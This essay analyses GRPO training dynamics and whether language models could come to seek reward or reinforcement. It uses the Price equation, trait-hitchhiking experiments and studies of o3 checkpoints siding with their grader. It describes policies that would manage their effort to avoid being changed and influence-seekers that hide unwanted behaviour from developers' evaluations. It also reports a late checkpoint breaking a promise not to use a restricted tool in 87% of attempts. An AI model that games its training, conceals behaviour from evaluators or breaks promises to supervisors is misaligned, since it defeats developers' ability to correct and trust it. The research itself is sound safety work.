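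A policy seeking to avoid being changed would instead try to get the same result on every attempt in a group. It would put effort into prompts it could solve reliably, so that every attempt succeeded, and none into harder ones, so that every attempt failed, because an occasional success would cause an update. It could still change through updates on other prompts or through a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

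### A disposition that some answers share

Training can also reinforce a disposition, such as checking each step, that appears in only some of a policy's answers. Answers in the same group that lack it provide the comparison.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a general equation for how such a trait spreads. It comes from evolutionary biology, where it is known as the Price equation. Let s be 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability. The change in the trait's frequency is then

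$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

A trait becomes more common if training tends to raise the probability of answers that have it, whether or not the trait causes those answers to succeed.

To apply this to effort, suppose the step multiplies each answer's probability by 1 plus a small number proportional to its expected advantage. Real networks only approximate this, because answers share parameters. Let c be the share of answers with the disposition, a their success rate, b the success rate of the other answers, and p the success rate of all answers together. The disposition's share then grows in proportion to

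$$c(1-c)\,(a-b)\,w_G(p).$$

The factor a − b is the difference the disposition makes to success. The table shows four prompts for a disposition that appears in 10% of answers, with groups of eight answers and division by the standard deviation. The last column is the average advantage of answers with the disposition minus the average advantage of answers without it.

| Prompt | Success with the disposition | Success without it | Difficulty weight | Difference in advantage |
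|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, disposition barely helps | 2% | 1% | 2.61 | 0.03 |
| Hard, disposition is decisive | 50% | 1% | 2.44 | 1.20 |
| Medium | 70% | 40% | 1.87 | 0.56 |
| Easy | 99% | 90% | 2.35 | 0.21 |

The two hard prompts have similar weights, but the disposition gains about 46 times as much from the second one. It gains most on prompts where it makes the difference between success and failure, which need not be the hardest ones. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves the four prompts in the same order, but the gain from the second hard prompt rises from 1.6 to 2.1 times the gain from the medium one.

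The disposition gains nothing when every answer has it, even if they all succeed. As the share of answers with it, c, rises from 10% to 50%, the factor c(1 − c) rises from 0.09 to 0.25, then falls as c increases further. A policy seeking to reinforce the disposition would therefore gain little from more effort on prompts where almost every answer already has it, and would gain more on prompts where many answers still lack it and fail.

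Soubki and colleagues show that traits can spread in this way even when the reward isn't based on them. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included a hint from another person, with eight answers per question. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. When it was right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint on a separate test. The Price equation closely matched this change.

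The experiment illustrates the role of a − b. Following a hint is a good strategy when the hint is right more often than the model's own calculation. Responses that follow the hint then succeed more often than the others, so GRPO makes following more common. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model wanted to reinforce this habit.

An influence-seeker, as *Fitness-Seekers* uses the term, is a disposition that acts to keep or increase its own influence on the model's behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* counts a disposition as highly influential if it strongly affects the model's actions in many different contexts. How an influence-seeker divided its effort would therefore depend on the advantage, how common each type of prompt was, and how widely the learned behaviour would generalise. A prompt of medium difficulty that represented thousands of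 others could be worth more to it than a rare hard one.

An influence-seeker would also have to consider selection by the developers, who evaluate a model before deploying it and may retrain or discard it if they dislike what they find. It might give up reward on a training task to avoid revealing unwanted behaviour, whereas a reward-seeker would take the reward. If developers tested mostly medium-difficulty tasks, an influence-seeker would put its effort there, even if GRPO gave more weight to very easy and very hard tasks.

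## Whether training would produce such a policy

GRPO's update reinforces dispositions whose answers get high advantages, whatever the policy is aiming at. This doesn't establish that training would also produce a policy that has some concept of reinforcement and acts to get it. Experiments have found models that side with their grader against users and developers, which is evidence of reward-seeking. But they don't show whether those models would choose reinforcement over reward, because both aims would lead to the same actions there.

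### Selection without an aim

The Price equation describes how a trait spreads without referring to the policy's goals. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers have some trait, and a training step multiplies the probability of each of these answers by 1.04 and of every other answer by 0.99. The trait's share rises by 0.8 percentage points, to 0.2 × 1.04, or 20.8%. Under the Price equation, this rise always equals the covariance between the multiplier ω and the trait score s, which is also 0.8 percentage points here.

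The full equation has a second term for traits whose score can itself change during the step:

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

This term is zero for any trait that can be determined from the text alone, since an answer that follows a hint still follows it after the update. It can matter for traits measured inside the network, because training may change how the model represents them.

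In the hint experiment described earlier, Soubki and colleagues measured hint-following on 512 arithmetic questions with four options each. They gave each question two wrong hints and calculated how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint named it. The measure is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them. They did three training runs with different random seeds for each level of hint accuracy, and three more without hints. Each run had 100 updates.

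| Accuracy of hints in training | Hint-following after training |
|---|---|
| No hints | Near 0 |
| 10% or 25% | Near 0 |
| 50%, 75% or 90% | Almost every wrong hint followed |

With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess. A hint that is right half the time was probably more accurate than the model's own attempts, because the model has only 0.5 billion parameters and its answers were limited to 16 tokens, which left little room to work through the problem.

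Averaged over seeds, the change computed from the Price equation was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. This agreement is more a check on the measurements than on a theory of training, because the equation holds for any change in the probabilities, including a random one. The equation also needs the updated policy as an input, so Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for past changes, not to forecast them.

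A forecast would need a rule for how rewards determine the multiplier. The earlier formula for how fast a disposition spreads assumed such a rule, which introduced the difficulty weight. Soubki and colleagues divided by the standard deviation in all their runs, so their results can't show whether the division changes which traits spread.

One experiment tested whether a trait's initial link to reward predicts whether training strengthens or weakens it. The experiment trained a model with 2 billion parameters on GSM8K for 20 updates and tracked 15 internal features. Features that were more active in correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those linked to wrong answers became less active. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, although accuracy kept improving after that.

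### Common habits have a head start

GRPO treats a correct answer the same whether it came from thinking about the grader or from habit. If both approaches succeed equally often, the one that was initially more common should spread faster, like the competing methods that Rad and colleagues studied.

A simulation by Soubki and colleagues illustrates this. Its policy has a separate adjustable number for each possible answer to each prompt, and sampling an answer changes that answer's number in proportion to its advantage. Suppose two answers are both always correct, and the policy gives one 20% of the time and the other 2%. The common one gets ten times as many updates of the same average size, so its number rises ten times as fast. The research group Geodesic lists such "rich-get-richer" dynamics among the main ideas in its *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which studies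 how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the outcome.

A policy that rarely thinks about its grader at the start of training would therefore not become a reward-seeker just because reward-seeking works. Thinking about the grader would have to work better than the policy's existing habits on at least some prompts, or improve faster than they do.

### Why a policy might come to aim at reward

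The behavioral selection model gives a general reason to expect this. It treats a network as a collection of cognitive patterns (computations that influence actions) and predicts that patterns gain influence if they lead to behaviour that training reinforces. A pattern that aims at something closely tied to its own selection should therefore gain influence, and reward is an obvious candidate.

If a coding agent is rewarded for passing tests and for scoring well with a reward model, a policy whose only goal is correct code will miss some reward, because it won't pass faulty tests or tailor its output to the reward model. A reward-seeking policy will do both, and so will get the full reward.

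Reward-seekers aren't the only policies that would earn high reward. A policy with some long-term goal could seek reward in order to survive training and pursue that goal later. A patchwork of narrower drives, one for each source of reward, could do equally well. Under the behavioral selection model, which of these training produces depends on other considerations, such as which patterns the language model already had from imitating human text, which are simplest to represent and which need the least reasoning. Nor does the behavioral selection model predict that training will find the best-rewarded policy, because training can't reinforce behaviour that the language model never tries.

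The opposing view, which Alex Turner argued for in 2022, is that reward shapes habits without becoming a goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept his central point, that a model can reliably earn high reward without having any concept of reward. In Turner's example, a robot has a circuit that makes it reach for rubbish whenever its vision system detects some. If reaching for rubbish is rewarded, training strengthens this circuit, whether or not the robot knows it is being rewarded.

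The two views disagree mainly about how well habits work in new environments. A habit of tidying rubbish doesn't help in an environment that rewards something else, whereas a policy that works out what each environment rewards, and acts on it, can use the same method there. If training keeps adding new environments, this method could be reinforced in all of them.

### Varied training environments

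The essay *Physics of RL* turns this into a toy model. It sorts a policy's attempts at each task into those that involve reward-seeking reasoning and those that don't, and gives each kind its own level of skill. The more often the policy uses one kind of reasoning, the faster its skill at that kind improves. Both kinds can eventually reach perfect performance.

In a single environment, reward-seeking wins over task-specific skill if it is more successful from the start and task-specific skill doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also win from an equal start if it improves much faster. Adding environments speeds up both kinds of learning, because progress in one environment carries over to similar ones. If reward-seeking has an initial advantage and carries over at least as well as task-specific skill, it wins given enough environments. The number needed grows roughly as a power of how rare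 reward-seeking is at the start. Simulations with varied environments gave the same general result.

The result depends heavily on these two conditions, and the essay describes several of its other assumptions as unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the policy when it does think about reward. One reader objected that the model leaves out the downsides of reasoning about reward. If such reasoning still relies on the ordinary skill for each task, a policy may do better by improving that skill directly. The essay proposes testing its assumptions on small language models whose skills researchers can measure or set in advance.

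In December 2026, Apollo Research, with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, followed with a more general framework, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It aims to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, giving researchers a shared basis for comparing and testing the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread.

### From reward to reinforcement

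These arguments give little reason to expect a policy that seeks reinforcement instead of reward. In a discussion below *Physics of RL*, its author explains that the model doesn't distinguish between a policy that reasons about what its grader will reward and one that reasons about what will update its weights, and counts both as reward-seeking. Redwood Research also expects the boundaries between such aims to blur in practice.

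On an ordinary pass-or-fail prompt with no limit on effort, the two aims lead to the same answers, so training can't favour one over the other, whether or not it divides by the standard deviation. It can favour one only where the aims lead to different answers, as with a shared budget, a length penalty or forecasts scored on the same event.

If tasks share a budget, training would put only weak pressure on a policy to favor the hard ones. Suppose two tasks share a token limit and the trainer compares the group's results on each task separately, with eight answers per group. The available effort could raise the success rate by 4.5 points on a task that the other answers in the group solve 5% of the time, or by 5 points on one that they solve 50% of the time. Working on the hard task would add 0.111 to the expected advantage, and working on the medium one would add 0.093, a difference of 0.018.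 In the earlier example, a disposition that raised success on a medium prompt from 40% to 70% gained 0.56, about thirty times that difference.

The pressure is much stronger in forecasting, where dividing by the standard deviation pushed forecasts towards 0 and 1. This can happen without the policy aiming for reinforcement. In the simulated version, the "language model" was a table of numbers, which can't represent reinforcement, and it still became as overconfident as the formula predicts. A policy that makes the choices of a reinforcement-seeker may therefore have learned them as habits.

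### Evidence of reward-seeking in trained models

A model that does what its grader rewards may be doing what its developers want, since the two usually agree. To tell these apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, training manuals and internal memos, in which the grader rewards one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite style. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy uses the style that the grader rewards in its documents, the model is choosing a style based on its beliefs about the grader.

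The other authority was the model's users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. This contrast was necessary because a model that learns only that its grader likes a style may infer that users like it too. In early experiments without the contrast, models made this kind of inference.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the released model. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

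Another experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed this. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, based on about 300 attempts per condition.

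| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. The large difference therefore arose mostly because it became much more honest when it believed honesty was rewarded. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model more honest, possibly because both discussed honesty at length.

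The method also worked on models with a known disposition. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided most with the authority it had learned to please. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, had a gap of 86 percentage points in favour of the grader, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that the gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 trained to cheat, whose tendency to cheat was also weaker.

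Evidence from model internals supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in Claude Fable 5, internal representations of whether an environment could be exploited became more distinct over training. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, which indicates that the model was using that representation.

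In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with a checker, and didn't find the effect. The replication was a course project, but its code and outputs are public. It suggests that training on checkable tasks isn't enough by itself to produce reward-seeking. It doesn't show whether the amount of training, its variety or something else explains the different results.

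These experiments also do not separate reward from reinforcement. They change which action the model believes its grader rewards, and with the siblings' results fixed, the better-rewarded action also gets the higher advantage, whatever the trainer divides by. A reinforcement-seeker would therefore have sided with the grader in all of these tests, just as a reward-seeker would. Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers both models that want reward for its own sake and models that want it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

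### What the policy would have to know

Even a policy that aimed at reinforcement might not respond to the division. The trainer calculates advantages after the policy has finished its answers and never shows them to it. To use the difficulty weight deliberately, the policy would need several facts:

- **The rule.** Published reports describe training with the standard deviation, the mean or nothing as the divisor, so a model could know about all three methods without knowing which one its own trainer uses.
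- **The group size.** The larger the group, the more the division matters. The threshold for choosing a prompt at 5% over one at 50%, which was 75% of the medium prompt's rise in groups of eight, falls to 46% in groups of 64.
- **Its own success rate on the prompt.** Suppose it mistook a 20% prompt for a 5% prompt in a group of eight. It would choose that prompt over the medium one when effort helped 75% as much, although the correct threshold is 88%. In between, it would get less reinforcement than a reward-seeker.

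It would also have to predict how much extra effort would help on each prompt, but so would a reward-seeker.

Reward is usually easier to work out than reinforcement. A coding task may include its tests, and in a mathematics problem the final answer clearly has to be right. *Physics of RL* argues that reward-seeking is always advantageous, assuming that the policy can infer the reward function. The relative ease of inferring reward is a reason to expect reward-seeking to arise before reinforcement-seeking, and perhaps without it. Training could still produce reinforcement-seeking habits in a policy that knew nothing about how successes are weighted, because the update applies the correct weights whether or not the policy knows them.

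### A test that could tell the aims apart

Habits can produce the same behavior as an aim, so a test would have to change what the model believes about the divisor while keeping its training history the same. An experimenter could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by fine-tuning several copies of one model, each on documents that describe a different rule but the same group size.

Each copy would then receive a set of tasks that share one token limit. The experimenter would measure beforehand how often the model solves each task and how much its success rate rises with more tokens. The documents would state that the trainer scores each task separately and compares the results within the group. This detail is needed because a single total reward would remove most of the difference between the aims.

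The table shows how much a reinforcement-seeker should value one percentage point of success on each task, relative to a medium task, if it believes groups contain 64 answers.

| Rule in the documents | Task at 5% | Task at 50% | Task at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Also divide by the standard deviation | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Also divide by the mean | 9.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

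A reward-seeker would split its tokens the same way in all the copies. A reinforcement-seeker would move tokens towards the hard task under either kind of division. The two kinds should have opposite effects on the easy task, which would help rule out the explanation that the documents simply made the model think about hard problems. Since an easy task has little room for improvement, the experimenter could look at where the model saves tokens when the limit is tight. Another control would be to describe groups of two, in which dividing by the standard deviation should make no difference.

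The choice of tasks matters more than their number. Most pairs of tasks would not distinguish the two aims, because effort helps much more on one task and either aim would favor putting effort there. With groups of 64, the informative pairs are those where effort improves success on the hard task by 46% to 100% of the improvement on the medium task.

The documents could also change the model's view of what its developers want. A model that learned that its trainer gives more weight to hard problems might work harder on them in order to be helpful. The documents would therefore need to make clear that the developers want as many tasks solved as possible, just as Højmark and colleagues set the grader's preference against someone else's. Højmark and colleagues also found that some models recognised such conflicts as tests and chose the answer they thought would look good. In some environments,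 the models seldom recalled what they had learned from the documents.

A forecasting version would be simpler, since it needs no token limit. The model would estimate the probability of an event after learning that its trainer scores all forecasts in a large group against the same outcome. If the evidence supports 0.8 and the model expects its siblings to forecast about 0.8, a reward-seeker would answer 0.8 under any rule. A reinforcement-seeker that believed the trainer divides by the standard deviation would answer about 0.94. Any overconfidence from earlier training would affect all the copies, so the experimenter would measure only the differences between their answers.

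If the copies behaved alike, the model might still be seeking reinforcement but be unable to work out how to get it. The experimenter could check this by asking the model which choice would get the most reinforcement, and by running the same test on a model deliberately trained to seek it. It would also make sense to start with models that already strongly favor what their grader rewards, such as the late o3 checkpoint, since a model that ignores its grader is unlikely to respond to its trainer's division by the standard deviation.
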